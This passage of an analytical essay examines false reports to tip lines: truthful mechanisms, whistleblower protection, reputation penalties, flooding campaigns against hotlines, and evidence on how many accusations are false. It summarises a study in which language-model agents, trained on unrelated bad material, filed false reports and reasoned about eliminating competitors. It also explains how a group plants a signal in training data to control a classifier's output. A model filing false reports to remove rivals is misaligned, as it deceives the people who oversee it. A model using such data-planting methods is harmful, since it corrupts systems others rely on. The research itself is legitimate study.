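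They also proved that without randomness, a truthful method can do worse and worse relative to the best classifier as the number of labellers grows. In earlier work, they found that truthful methods close to the optimum are effectively impossible when people care about different cases. A tip line is much more like this situation, since Daniel cares about Marek's shop and most other callers have never heard of it.

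But a more basic problem with applying these theorems to denunciations is that a labeller counts as honest when they state what they want the model to output. Daniel wants the software to output "weapons" for a shop that he knows has none, so his false report would count as honest. If the random draw picked him, the method would give him the raid on Marek that he wanted. The theorems suit sincere disagreements, such as which kinds of complaint the police should treat as urgent, but offer little protection against lies about facts.

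### Informants who fear retaliation

Honest reporters may also have a lot to lose. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), by the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel, models a situation in which an authority relies on reports it cannot verify and the accused person can threaten to retaliate if the authority intervenes.

A worker may know that the foreman is stealing, but the foreman has threatened to punish the worker if an inspector ever comes. If the inspector comes whenever the worker reports and never otherwise, the foreman can tell from a visit that the worker talked. The foreman also loses nothing by making the threat, because a frightened worker stays silent, no inspector comes, and the foreman never has to carry it out. An inspector who acts on every report, and only on reports, may therefore receive none.

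The remedy is to visit some workplaces that no one has reported, so that a visit is weaker evidence that a worker talked. Suppose the inspector visits half of the workplaces that someone reports and 10 percent of the others. If reports come from one workplace in twenty, only 21 percent of visits follow a report. To keep his threat credible, the foreman must now sometimes punish a worker who said nothing. This is a burden on him, and it gives workers less reason to stay silent.

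Among 1,000 workplaces with 50 reports, an inspector who randomised would ignore 25 reports and make 120 visits, 95 of them to places that nobody had reported. These drawbacks may be acceptable when a visit means an afternoon checking the accounts. The police could hardly justify breaking down the doors of randomly chosen shops to hide who had informed on Marek, so the method suits authorities whose first response is mild.

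Chassang and Padró i Miquel also argue that an authority can learn something from reports it cannot verify, even when some reporters are malicious. By varying how strongly it responds and watching how the number of complaints changes, it can estimate a range for the amount of wrongdoing. They advise responding weakly at first, so that people start to complain, and then stepping up enforcement without making visits reveal more about whether anyone complained. This helps to estimate how common an offence is, but it cannot establish whether a particular foreman is a thief.

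### Experiments on rewards and protection

Laura Boudreau, Sylvain Chassang and colleagues tested a version of this idea in a field experiment in Bangladesh, described in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023). They surveyed workers at a large garment manufacturer by phone. For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so a recorded complaint did not prove that the worker had made one. After allowing for the random complaints, the share of workers reporting physical harassment rose from 1.5 to about 6 percent, sexual harassment from 1.8 to about 7 percent, and threatening behaviour from 9.9 to about 14 percent.

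The most natural explanation is that many victims had been afraid to speak, but the survey could not verify individual answers, so some may have been false. Chassang and Christian Zehnder ran laboratory experiments in which they knew the truth. Random recording again produced more information than direct questions, but some participants made false accusations, which left a small but persistent error in the estimates.

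Legal protection can attract false reports when it is easy to get. In *Whistleblower Protection: Theory and Experimental Evidence* (2020), Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider ran a laboratory experiment in which employees could report their managers. When employees could get protection just by saying they believed the manager had done wrong, both truthful and fraudulent reports increased. The fraudulent reports gave prosecutors less reason to investigate, which weakened deterrence. These effects were smaller when protection required facts. This fits the formula because protection from dismissal adds to *B* for an employee who expects to lose their job, whether or not the manager has done anything wrong.

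There is less direct evidence on money. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), by Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo, found in a laboratory experiment that financial rewards made people more likely to report law-breaking. But it studied willingness to report real offences, so it does not show whether rewards would lead people to invent offences.

*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) uses court records to study the US False Claims Act, under which people who sue over fraud against the government generally receive 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers. After financial incentives grew stronger, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits, the government joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in a settlement. If the money had mainly attracted liars, those shares should have fallen. The result is encouraging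 for rewards that depend on a proven case, but it is weak evidence on paying cash for a name, because a whistleblower under this law normally needs documents and a lawyer, and gets nothing if the case fails.

Protecting whistleblowers can also increase reporting without making the authority more likely to accept the reports, according to a mathematical model of British hospitals in Ercole's *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026). A colleague who confirms a whistleblower's account has to give evidence, which invites questions about the colleague's own conduct. Protecting the whistleblower's job does not reduce that risk, so colleagues may stay silent even when they believe the report. Ercole proposes an amnesty for colleagues who come forward, modelled on leniency for members of price-fixing cartels.

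### Reputation as a penalty

An authority that cannot fine people for false reports can still give their reports less weight. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested reputation rules on language-model agents in three simulations: a market for social media posts, a contest between chatbots, and a shared fishery. Agents could report rivals for breaking the rules, and a successful report removed the rival. Half of the agents were "bad". The researchers had trained some of these on unrelated material, such as bad medical advice, without teaching them to abuse the reporting system. These agents still filed many false reports in the first two simulations, and some reasoned explicitly about using reports to eliminate competitors.

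Under the most reliable rule, an agent with *v* confirmed reports and *n* rejected ones has a reputation of

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *n*))

Newcomers start with a reputation of 0.67. The factor *k* makes a false report lower an agent's reputation more than a true one raises it, and each further false report lowers it more than the last. Without this escalation, an agent could keep up its reputation indefinitely by mixing true reports with false ones. Each report adds its sender's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused, and a small language model checks the accused once that score reaches 0.67.

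Ye and Steinhardt scored each rule by how well it removed bad agents while sparing good ones, with 1 meaning no better than chance. Against the specially trained agents, this rule scored 2.76 in the social media market and 2.39 in the chatbot contest. Removing every reported agent scored only 1.33 and 1.10. A harsher rule, which removed any reporter whose report the checker rejected, scored as high as 6.83 against agents explicitly told to abuse the system. But it scored 0.72, worse than chance, against the specially trained agents in the chatbot contest. It punished good agents for honest mistakes and for the checker's errors.

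These results are about software, and the checker had a great advantage over the police because it could read a record of what the accused had recently done. The rule would have done little about Daniel. With *k* set to 3, twenty accurate tips about shoplifters would give him a reputation of 0.96. One exposed lie would reduce it to 0.85, still higher than a newcomer's and enough to trigger a check by itself. It would fall to 0.54 only after he had been caught three times. Escalating penalties work against people who lie repeatedly, and Daniel has little reason to do that because he has only one rival on his street.

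Another option is to reward reporters according to later outcomes. In *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026) studied banks that share warnings about money laundering and are tempted to report too little. In their scheme, banks earn credit only after investigators have established which transactions were criminal. In simulations with artificial transaction data and no people or real banks, this achieved 87 percent of the best possible outcome for society. Requiring banks to share information without such credit achieved 56 percent, hardly more than the 54 percent achieved when they worked alone.

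### When reporters collude

Schemes that compare reports with one another become weaker as more reporters collude. Song, Rolandi and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction*, designed such a scheme for carbon credits, which pay landowners for the carbon stored in their soil. Several reporters estimate the carbon at a site, and each earns more the better their estimate predicts the others'.

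With eight reporters, the scheme compares someone who lies alone with seven honest peers. If four reporters agree to raise their estimates by the same amount, each has only four honest peers, and each one's penalty is about four-sevenths of a lone liar's. In a group of seven, it falls to one-seventh. If all eight take part, they receive no penalty, because their estimates still agree. Song and colleagues tested the scheme's statistics on 37,280 European soil samples, but with eight machine-learning models in place of human reporters, so the test did not measure whether people would collude.

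*Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) models reviewers of scientific papers who secretly agree to help one another. It assumes that larger groups are more likely to be detected because they leave a clearer pattern. A detector that is very sensitive to group size can then keep groups small, even if it never catches a pair. An agency that uses peer scoring could add such a detector, but this result is also mathematical and has not been tested on real reviewers.

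### Penalties also silence honest reporters

The main objection to all these penalties is that honest people will fear them too. Suppose the authority mistakes 5 percent of honest reports for lies. An honest report then has an expected cost of $100 with a $2,000 penalty, and $345 with the $6,900 penalty from the earlier example. Daniel may still accept that risk for a $1,000 gain, but a passer-by who saw a burglary and has nothing to gain from reporting it will probably stay silent.

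The soil scheme has the same problem in an extreme form. Landowners can inflate their carbon readings by drying the soil, and in one version of the scheme they must put down a deposit that they lose if the software flags them for it. Inflating a reading by 20 percent would earn a typical landowner $483. The software detects this only 7.7 percent of the time and wrongly accuses honest landowners 5 percent of the time, so cheating raises the risk of losing the deposit by just 2.7 percentage points. To make cheating unprofitable, the deposit must therefore be $17,785. False alarms would then cost an honest landowner about $890 per round on average, out of earnings of $4,269.

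Defenders of penalties reply that an authority should raise the chance of catching false reports before it raises the penalty, and should punish only those it can prove lied deliberately. Ye and Steinhardt's results also support a milder penalty, because agents that lost only influence after a false report could recover from an honest mistake, while removal was permanent.

The authority can also reduce what a liar stands to gain. If the police respond to a tip about Marek by first asking to see his back room, the accusation may be worth $500 to Daniel instead of $1,000. A 12.5 percent chance of exposure is then enough to deter him. This adds no risk for honest reporters, although some may be less willing to speak if they expect little to happen.

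Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, make a related argument for leniency. They model a person in power who may abuse several others, each of whom can report him. When the punishment for a conviction far outweighs the abuser's benefit from the abuse, potential accusers have a strong reason to report if they expect others to do so. Their reports then depend so much on these expectations that the reports reveal almost nothing about whether abuse occurred, and abuse becomes likely. Reducing the punishment can make the reports informative again.

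An authority cannot impose any of these penalties on someone it cannot identify. Full anonymity lets a frightened worker report a violent foreman, but it also reduces *c* to zero for Daniel. Some authorities therefore record reporters' names but keep them secret from the accused, and some laws require reporters to identify themselves. The worker must then trust that nobody in the office will tell the foreman.

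## The view that flooding a reporting system is legitimate resistance

Schemes that reward honesty are based on the assumption that the authority ought to receive honest reports. People who defend flooding reject that assumption for some authorities. People threatened by a tip line usually cannot close it, read its files or stop their neighbours from using it, but they can send it false data.

### The case for false data

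Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum made the fullest case for this view in their book *Obfuscation* (2015). They define obfuscation as deliberately adding ambiguous, confusing or misleading information to interfere with surveillance. One of their examples is chaff, the strips of foil that bomber crews dropped in the Second World War to fill enemy radar screens with false echoes. Another is TrackMeNot, a browser extension that Nissenbaum helped create. It sends random searches so that a search company cannot easily tell which ones are the user's own.

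Brunton and Nissenbaum base their case on unequal knowledge and power. Organisations that collect data know a great deal about people who know little about them, and refusing to take part may mean giving up a job, a loan or a phone. People who can't hide or negotiate can still make the data less useful. Brunton and Nissenbaum accept that this involves dishonesty and waste, and that it can spoil data that other people rely on. They think it can still be justified if the purpose is good enough and no less harmful method would work.

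Vincent and colleagues also argue that a large group could corrupt some of the data a company relies on and offer to stop in return for a change in policy. But they consider this kind of data poisoning harder to carry out than withholding data, and more doubtful legally and ethically. They also expect a constant arms race. If the company finds and deletes the false data, the group has achieved no more than if it had withheld its data.

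Sending false data would achieve even less on a tip line than on a music service. Deleting a joke report loses the tip line only the time spent reading it, because the joker was never going to report anyone, whereas a music service still lacks a listener's real tastes after it deletes the false data.

Laufer and Grupen note that the examples in *Obfuscation* do not include reporting systems, and they extend the idea to cover them. This is a bigger step than it looks because flooding a tip line interferes with other people's reports, including those from people who want help, whereas TrackMeNot obscures a record of the user's own searches.

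### The VOICE call logs

In April 2017, the first Trump administration opened the Victims of Immigration Crime Engagement (VOICE) hotline. Opponents soon called it to report space aliens. Laufer and Grupen studied 5,164 call logs from that year, grouping them by topic with software that converts texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers.

Genuine calls far outnumbered worthless ones among logs of under 150 words, but the share of worthless calls rose sharply above that length. Laufer and Grupen think the people who made worthless calls wanted to waste the operators' time. Word counts are only a rough guide to how much time a call took, since a caller who plays music for ten minutes may leave a very short log.

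The software also sorted the worthless calls into more topics than the genuine ones, 34 compared with 13. Topics among the worthless calls included UFOs, insults to operators, political speeches and silence, while most of the genuine calls were requests for information or possible tips. Within each topic, the worthless calls resembled one another almost as closely as the genuine ones did, which Laufer and Grupen take as a sign of coordinated campaigns. Many people could also have thought of the same joke independently.

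On average, the worthless calls were much further in meaning from a typical genuine call than the genuine calls were. Laufer and Grupen conclude that the callers had disguised them poorly, and that a quick look at the topics would pick out most of them. However, they had sorted the calls by hand before comparing them, so a calm caller's report of an invented burglary would probably have been counted as genuine. The study shows that obvious spam is easy to separate, but it cannot measure how many convincing lies the hotline received.

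Laufer and Grupen warn that jokes spread well on social media but may do little to confuse an agency, and that false reports do more damage the more they resemble true ones. They expected language models to make such reports easy to produce in large numbers.

The calls did not close VOICE. The Biden administration replaced it in 2021, and the second Trump administration brought it back in 2025.

### Later campaigns

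In 2021 the anti-abortion group Texas Right to Life set up a website for anonymous tips about illegal abortions, and opponents filled it with jokes and pornography. The flood drew attention to the site, but it went offline because its hosting company, GoDaddy, decided that it broke the company's privacy rules.

In May 2024, Utah opened an online form for complaints about violations of a new law restricting which bathrooms transgender people may use in government buildings. Activists flooded the form with false reports to shield trans residents and their allies from complaints that could lead to an investigation, according to AP's *Transgender activists flood a Utah tip line with false reports* (2024). Within two weeks the state auditor, John Dougall, had received more than 10,000 frivolous complaints and found no legitimate ones, according to the Utah State Auditor's *State Auditor Releases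 Sample of Frivolous HB 257-Related Complaints* (2024). The form stayed online, and staff deleted the great majority of the complaints at the first screening. Dougall told Utah News Dispatch that a few hundred had looked more plausible, but their facts did not match.

The flood probably didn't protect anyone, because Dougall's office could investigate only government bodies, not individuals. But it did have a political effect. Dougall, a Republican, complained publicly about his new job as a "bathroom monitor" and, according to Harris (2024), thought the response showed that the law was not well thought out.

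A more famous story of successful flooding is false. In January 2025 people shared a claim that ICE had paused its tip line because so many callers had reported Elon Musk. Schenk (2025), in *Fact Check*, traced the claim to a satirical post. When Schenk's organisation rang the number, a recording said the line was not accepting reports and sent callers to a web form. That message may have made the claim easier to believe.

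People have also flooded tip lines that help immigrants or monitor the agents who arrest them. In January 2026, during an immigration crackdown in Maine, the state's attorney general set up an email address for reports of abuse by federal agents. The Maine Monitor's *Maine set up a tipline for ICE abuse. Here's what it got* describes 98 submissions in the first month. About two dozen concerned ICE and were too sensitive to release. Most of the rest were spam, jokes or praise for ICE, and 39 were notices from mailing lists that somebody had signed the address up for. An employee had to unsubscribe from each list. The office kept the line open and said credible reports still came in occasionally.

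The police-support group Blue Lives Matter claimed a far larger campaign that month. In a post quoted in Legal Insurrection's *Blue Lives Matter Reveals Pro-ICE Decoy Operation With 'Combat Veterans, Off-Duty Officers'*, it estimated that activists' hotlines for reporting ICE's whereabouts had received well over 100,000 false reports. Nobody has confirmed the figure, and the group had a strong incentive to inflate it.

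A large number of tips does not by itself show that anyone is flooding a reporting system. In October 2026 the Justice Department began paying for tips about fraud. Raw Story's *Rough start for Trump's fraud hotline as it 'instantly backfires'* (2026) reports that social media users responded with mock tips about the president and his family. Days later an official said the department had received thousands of tips (Bacall, 2026, *DOJ flooded with thousands of fraud tips after cash incentive launch*). The official presented this as good news and did not say how many were genuine.

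### Planting a signal in the training data

These campaigns all tried to overwhelm or annoy the people who read reports. A group could instead try to change what a model learns from the reports. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) works out how large such a group must be to succeed. The paper considers gig workers and consumers rather than informants, and it calls its approach "decidedly not adversarial" because the group's members are pursuing legitimate interests that differ from the company's.

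In their model, a share *α* of the people who supply training data agree to add the same signal to their examples, such as an unusual formatting mark, and to change the labels to a target label the group has chosen. The company trains a classifier on everyone's examples. The group succeeds if the classifier gives the target label to ordinary cases with the signal added. *S*(*α*) is the share of cases in which this works.

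Hardt and colleagues proved a lower limit on success, and their 2024 revision corrected how it depends on the quality of the classifier. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, give a general version, which for a single group becomes

*S*(*α*) ≥ 1 − *ξ* × (*Δ* + 2*ε*)/(1 − 2*ε*) × (1 − *α*)/*α*

- *ξ* (xi) is the largest share of ordinary data that already contains the signal.
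- *Δ* (delta) measures how badly the target label fits. It is the largest lead, in probability, that the most likely label has over the target among ordinary cases with the signal.
- *ε* (epsilon) measures how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one for its training data. It is 0 for a perfect classifier and always below 0.5.

Suppose a perfect classifier trains on 100,000 examples, and the group supplies 1 percent of them, or 1,000, all containing the signal. If one in a thousand of the other 99,000 also contains it, that makes 99 ordinary examples with the signal. With *Δ* at 0.9, another label leads the group's label among those 99 by at most 89 examples. They can outweigh at most 89 of the group's 1,000 examples, so the group succeeds at least 91 percent of the time.

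The table gives the guaranteed success rate for other values, again with *Δ* at 0.9 and a perfect classifier.

| Ordinary examples with the signal | Group supplies 0.1% of the data | Group supplies 1% | Group supplies 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% | 99% | More than 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 91% | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | No guarantee | 11% | 83% |

A tiny group can control what a model does with a very rare signal, but it has little influence over features that appear in many people's data.

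Hardt and colleagues tested this on 29,783 résumés from a platform for freelancers. They trained a small language model more than 2,000 times to predict which of ten computing skills each person had. When the group changed both text and labels, it consistently succeeded by altering fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés, or less than 0.5 percent. When it could change only the text, it needed to alter about 10 percent of the résumés that already had the target label, or 1 to 5 percent of the dataset, depending on the skill. Even then, the model reliably included the target skill among its predictions but did not reliably rank it first.

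Tip lines resemble the harder case because staff choose the labels. They also differ because people who fear denunciation don't write the reports about themselves, whereas a freelancer can add the signal to their own résumé. To protect them, the model would have to learn to ignore reports containing a detail that hostile reporters mention anyway, such as the name of a neighbourhood. Because such details are common, the group would have to be large. If the group succeeded, the model would also ignore reports of real emergencies in that neighbourhood.

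The theory also explains why such groups are hard to form. If joining carries a burden *c*, and people who stay out still get a fraction *γ* (gamma) of the benefit, Hardt and colleagues show that joining is worthwhile only when *S*(*α*) is above *c*/(1 − *γ*). When *c* is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, success must exceed 40 percent. Making a tip line useless also protects people who stayed out, so they might get 90 percent of the benefit. With the same burden, success would then have to exceed 200 percent, which is impossible. Joke reports may avoid this problem because people enjoy sending them, even if the jokes do little to confuse the agency.

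### Several groups at once

Groups with different aims may act on the same system without knowing about one another. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, repeated the résumé experiment with two groups. In one version, each group succeeded almost every time when it acted alone, but success could fall to about 25 percent when both acted. The groups used different characters as signals for different targets, but the software that prepared the text for the model treated the two characters as identical, so each group unknowingly contradicted the other. When two groups used different signals for the same target, neither group's success rate fell much.

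The 2025 bound from Battiloro and colleagues includes a penalty for conflict between groups with different targets. With a perfect classifier, a group's guaranteed success falls by the overlap between the groups' signals times the ratio of the rival groups' combined size to its own. A group with 1 percent of the data, facing rivals with 3 percent and a 10 percent overlap, loses 0.1 × 3, or 30 percentage points. If those rivals adopt the same target, the penalty disappears.

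That version assumes unlimited data. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extends it to finite datasets and shows how a group can calculate a guarantee while knowing little or nothing about the others. The guarantees held for classifiers trained on artificial and US Census data. The paper also cites a finding that differentially private training, which limits how much any one record can affect a model, can hinder such groups.

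Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a working tip line. The results still suggest that more resistance does not always cause more disruption, because uncoordinated groups can cancel out one another's effects.

### What flooding does to true reports

A flooded line may miss people in danger. Suppose that on a normal day a line receives *t* true reports that each prevent harm *B*, and *m* malicious reports that each cause harm *H*. Its net value is *tB* − *mH*. If a flood means that staff can handle only a share *s* of the reports, chosen at random, the value becomes

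*s*(*tB* − *mH*)

Flooding a reporting line reduces its benefits and harms in the same proportion, so it helps only if the line was already doing more harm than good. If staff can open one report in ten, a false accusation has a 90 percent chance of going unread, but so does a woman's true report that her violent husband keeps rifles, and she would then get no help.

Staff deleting thousands of joke reports will look for ones that seem serious rather than choose at random, which further weakens the defenders' case. Daniel's report includes a street, a van and a day of the week, so staff would probably keep it. They might discard a report from a frightened caller who gives few details in a second language. Flooding can therefore remove weak reports and leave those from well-informed liars.

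Defenders can reply that some channels receive few true reports worth saving. Utah's auditor found none among the first 10,000, and anyone in immediate danger there could still call the police. This reply is good for a form that exists only to enforce one disputed law, but much weaker for ICE's tip line, which also takes reports of terrorism and sex trafficking, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, or for VOICE, where many of the genuine callers wanted information.

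Measures against bad-faith reports can also harm honest callers. A hotline run by the Maine Immigrant Rights Coalition receives between 80 and 200 calls a day, and an organiser told The Maine Monitor that fewer than 10 percent are in bad faith. Volunteers limit bad-faith calls by not answering anonymous callers, so an immigrant who hides their number out of fear gets no answer either.

### Harm to bystanders

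False reports can hurt people who have nothing to do with the dispute. Documented's *When Unfounded ICE Alerts Go Viral* found that false sightings of immigration agents in New York had spread panic and discouraged immigrants from going about their lives. In the San Francisco area, a fake government flyer announced raids at three schools and two malls. In KQED's *Fake Flyer Warning of SF Area ICE Raids*, the director of a community centre said that responding to false reports was physically and mentally draining. Perhaps few of the people who spread such rumours meant harm, but a deliberate campaign would have the same effects.

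Defenders of flooding point out that absurd reports, such as UFO sightings, accuse nobody, but these are also easy to delete. Plausible reports are harder to delete because they name believable people and places, including addresses where someone lives. A campaign that managed to confuse the police would therefore do to strangers what Daniel did to Marek.

Defenders of flooding can respond by treating it as protest rather than sabotage. Absurd reports can then succeed by showing how many people object, as they arguably did in Utah, even if staff delete them within seconds. This is the most persuasive defence of the campaigns so far, but those who use it give up the claim that flooding protects people from denunciation.

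### The same weapon in other hands

Persecutors can use the same methods. Vincent and colleagues point out that hate groups already exploit gaps in search results to spread their material, and ask why such groups would not also corrupt data in other ways. They also note that people with technical skills, who tend to be relatively privileged, are best placed to carry out sophisticated data poisoning.

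Defenders of flooding reply that strikes and boycotts can serve bad causes too, and that a method should be judged by who uses it against whom. Karan and colleagues object to the usual language of "attackers" and "defenders" because it assumes that the system deserves defending. Brunton and Nissenbaum argue that obfuscation is easiest to justify for people who have no better way to protect themselves. By that standard, trans residents of Utah have a stronger case for using it than supporters of a federal agency that can already make arrests.

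This argument may settle who is justified in flooding a reporting system, but not who benefits if everyone does it. Utah could assign paid staff to delete 10,000 complaints, and ICE could add people to its tip line. Volunteers who sort through false reports to a hotline have less time for the callers it exists to help. If flooding becomes a normal tactic on all sides, channels run by people with little money or power are the most likely to fail.

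## How many reports are false, and can anyone tell?

The share of a tip line's reports that are false partly determines whether flooding the line helps people. It also affects the case for checking reports, weighting them or fining people who lie. Published figures seldom establish this share, because they often merge four different outcomes.

A high rate of unsubstantiated reports does not show how many were lies, because "unsubstantiated" means roughly that an investigator looked into a report and failed to prove it. Suppose a neighbour tells a benefits office that a woman who claims as a single parent lives with a man who has a job. If the office never looks into it, nobody learns whether it is true. If an investigator does look, they may fail to prove it, or they may establish that the man is her brother and lives elsewhere. In that last case the report is false, but it is a lie only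 if the neighbour knew it was false.

### Benefit fraud in the United Kingdom

The best British figures on reports from the public are old, covering the financial years 2015–16 and 2016–17. In those two years, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) closed 332,850 cases after such reports, according to data The Independent obtained through freedom of information laws. In 287,950 of them, or 87 percent, the DWP had found little or no evidence for the claim. Those cases include true reports that nobody could prove as well as lies and mistakes, so 87 percent is not the share of reports that were false.

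Newer figures cover all fraud investigations, whatever prompted them. *Social Security Benefits* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2025) is a minister's written answer to a question about how many investigations find no wrongdoing. Among investigations concluded in 2024–25, the department corrected the benefit in 2,191 cases and changed nothing in 8,075. So 79 percent ended without a change, but that is not the share that found no wrongdoing. The department may correct a benefit after an honest mistake on a form, or leave a fraudulent claim unchanged because the evidence was weak.

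The confirmation rate depends heavily on what counts as confirmation. About 21 percent of these investigations confirmed a problem if a corrected payment is enough, but prosecutors took up only 6 percent of the department's regional investigations.

### Child-abuse hotlines

Using the newest US federal data, which cover the year to September 2024, Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a critical analysis of the official report, estimates that child welfare agencies received 4.365 million referrals. Staff screened out about 2.3 million of these without an investigation, often because the caller had not alleged abuse or had given too little information. Of the children in the remaining cases, agencies classed 15.8 percent as victims and found the allegations about 56.2 percent unsubstantiated. Most of the others either were offered services with no finding either way or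 were children, such as siblings, about whom nobody had alleged anything.

In *False Allegations* (2024), NCCPR, an advocacy group that opposes needless removals of children, concludes from similar figures that nearly four-fifths of investigated children are victims of allegations that are "just plain false". The official definition of "unsubstantiated" does not support this. According to the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025), the term means that there was not enough evidence under state law to conclude or suspect maltreatment. Child Welfare Monitor also cites research in which a hotline report predicted later reports and children's development almost as well as a substantiated report did. Someone repeatedly making false reports could explain the link to later reports, but not the link to children's development.

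Substantiation also depends on the law. New York recently raised its standard of proof from "some credible evidence" to "a fair preponderance of the evidence", so a report that would once have been substantiated may now not be. In 2024 the rate of confirmed victims ranged from 1.2 per 1,000 children in New Jersey to 15.4 in Maine, but children in Maine were probably not thirteen times as likely to suffer abuse.

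US agencies rarely record that someone lied. In the year to September 2023, they marked 588 of 3,728,421 children's cases as "intentionally false". Only six jurisdictions used the category, and even in those six it made up about 0.12 percent of cases.

Canadian researchers ask caseworkers directly whether an unfounded report was fabricated, and get a figure nearly fifty times as high. *Child Custody Disputes in Child Maltreatment-Related Investigations in Ontario in 2023* (Black, Lefebvre and Fallon, 2025) estimated results for 92,691 maltreatment investigations from a sample of 5,011. Caseworkers substantiated maltreatment in 44 percent and suspected it in another 3 percent. They judged 47 percent unfounded but not fabricated, and 6 percent fabricated. In another 1 percent, they judged the report unfounded but could not tell whether it was fabricated. Differences in what caseworkers record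 probably explain more of the gap between the two countries than differences in people's honesty do.

If the Ontario caseworkers are right, most unfounded reports are honest errors. The Child Welfare Research Portal's *Good faith unsubstantiated allegations are more common than false allegations* gives the example of a bruise from a playground injury that someone mistakes for a sign of abuse.

The share of reports that are deliberately false varies greatly with who makes them. Department of Justice Canada's *Malicious Referrals, Custody Disputes and Police Involvement* analyzes an estimated 170,710 investigations across Canada in 2008. Caseworkers thought 5.5 percent of these began with a deliberately false report. The study calls such reports malicious, but it would count a spiteful report that proved true as substantiated.

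| Who reported | Substantiated | Unfounded and judged a lie | Unfounded, intent unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 55% | 1% | 3% |
| Relatives | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Parents | 44% | 12% | 13% |
| Neighbours and friends | 33% | 16% | 17% |
| Anonymous reporters | 22% | 23% | 28% |

Between 23 and 51 percent of anonymous reports could be lies, depending on how many were lies among the cases where the caseworker could not tell. An earlier national study from 1998, analysed in *False allegations of abuse and neglect when parents separate* (Trocmé and Bala, 2005), found a similar pattern, with lies making up 4 percent of reports overall and 25 percent of anonymous reports. The figures for anonymous reports are the best available on Daniel's kind of report, and they are much higher than the overall rate. The overall rate is low largely because most reports that lead to a child-abuse investigation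 come from teachers, police officers and other professionals. In the United States, professionals made over 70 percent of the screened-in referrals in 2023, according to Child Trends' *Referrals to Child Welfare Agencies for Child Maltreatment Continue to Rise*.

All the Canadian figures rest on caseworkers' opinions at the end of a first investigation, and nobody checked those opinions independently. A caseworker who distrusts anonymous callers may be quicker to call their reports lies. The figures also exclude every report that staff screened out.

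Custody disputes show how unstable such judgements can be. *Child Custody / Access Disputes in Child Maltreatment-Related Investigations in Ontario in 2018* (Black, Fallon and colleagues, 2023) puts the share of fabricated reports in these disputes at 4 percent in 2018, down from 14 percent in 2013. In 2023 it was 6 percent, the same as in cases without a dispute. Parents presumably did not become that much more honest between 2013 and 2018. In another 9 percent of the 2018 dispute cases, the caseworker did not know whether the report was fabricated, so the true share may be higher.

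### Immigration tips

The official notices about the US immigration tip line collected by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project do not include a figure for how many tips prove true. Arrests are the outcome that does become public. Reuters (2026) reported from internal data that, from the start of Donald Trump's second term through February 2026, ICE arrested more than 800 people after tips from airport security officials. Those tips came from officials rather than the public, and a success rate cannot be calculated without the total number of tips.

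ICE also measures its performance by arrests. It beat its arrest goals in fiscal 2025 and then raised its annual target for arrests of people with a criminal history or pending charges, according to FedScoop's *ICE credits technology, data-sharing for exceeding arrest goals* (2026).

An arrest is poor evidence that a tip was true. Suppose someone falsely reports a neighbour as a gang member, and agents arrest the neighbour because his visa has expired. An agency that counts arrests would record the false tip as a success. WCBI's *Less than 14% of those arrested by ICE in Trump's 1st year* (2026) reports that nearly 40 percent of the people ICE arrested in Trump's first year back in office had no criminal record, so such cases may not be rare. But this figure does not measure false tips, because some of those people may have been gang members whom no court had convicted.

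### How most accusations can be wrong when few people lie

Suppose that 100 of a city's 100,000 residents belong to an armed group. Each member has a 30 percent chance of being reported, and each innocent resident has a 0.2 percent chance. The police can then expect

- 100 × 0.3 = 30 true accusations
- 99,900 × 0.002 ≈ 200 false accusations

The chance that a single accusation is right is 30/(30 + 200), or about 13 percent. Yet even if each false accusation came from a different liar, 99.8 percent of residents would not have lied.

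Most of the 200 false reports may be honest mistakes. If one in ten is a lie, which is close to the share among unfounded reports in Ontario, there are 20 lies and 180 mistakes. Removing every lie would then raise the share of accusations that are true only from 13 to 14 percent. Agencies that worry mainly about liars can therefore miss the larger source of harm. But the 20 people someone lied about may be in more danger, because a liar can pick details that will pass a check.

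The same numbers also give tip lines some support. A resident picked at random has a 0.1 percent chance of belonging to the group, and an accusation makes membership about 130 times as likely. That is a good reason to investigate, but the chance is still only about 13 percent, which is a very poor reason to force entry into a home.

The share of accusations that are true depends heavily on how common the offence is. If the city had 1,000 members instead of 100, the same reporting habits would produce 300 true accusations and 198 false ones, so 60 percent would be true. Caseworkers substantiated 44 percent of Ontario investigations, but nobody can apply that figure to tips about hidden weapons.

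Investigators make mistakes too. Suppose they confirm 90 percent of the true accusations and mistakenly confirm 10 percent of the false ones. They will then have confirmed accusations against 27 members and 20 innocent people, and the police will be unable to tell from their own files which people are innocent. The police will report that 47 of the 230 accusations, or 20 percent, were correct, when the real figure was 30, or 13 percent.

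### Why agencies seldom learn their own error rate

Agencies that act on reports get much less feedback about their mistakes than hospitals do. A hospital that misreads an X-ray, for example, often finds out because the patient comes back.

Agencies rarely look again at reports they have dismissed. Nobody knows how many of the 2.3 million referrals that US child welfare agencies screened out in 2024 were true. An agency may learn that it dismissed a true report if a second person reports the same family or a child is badly hurt. Otherwise, its records won't show the mistake.

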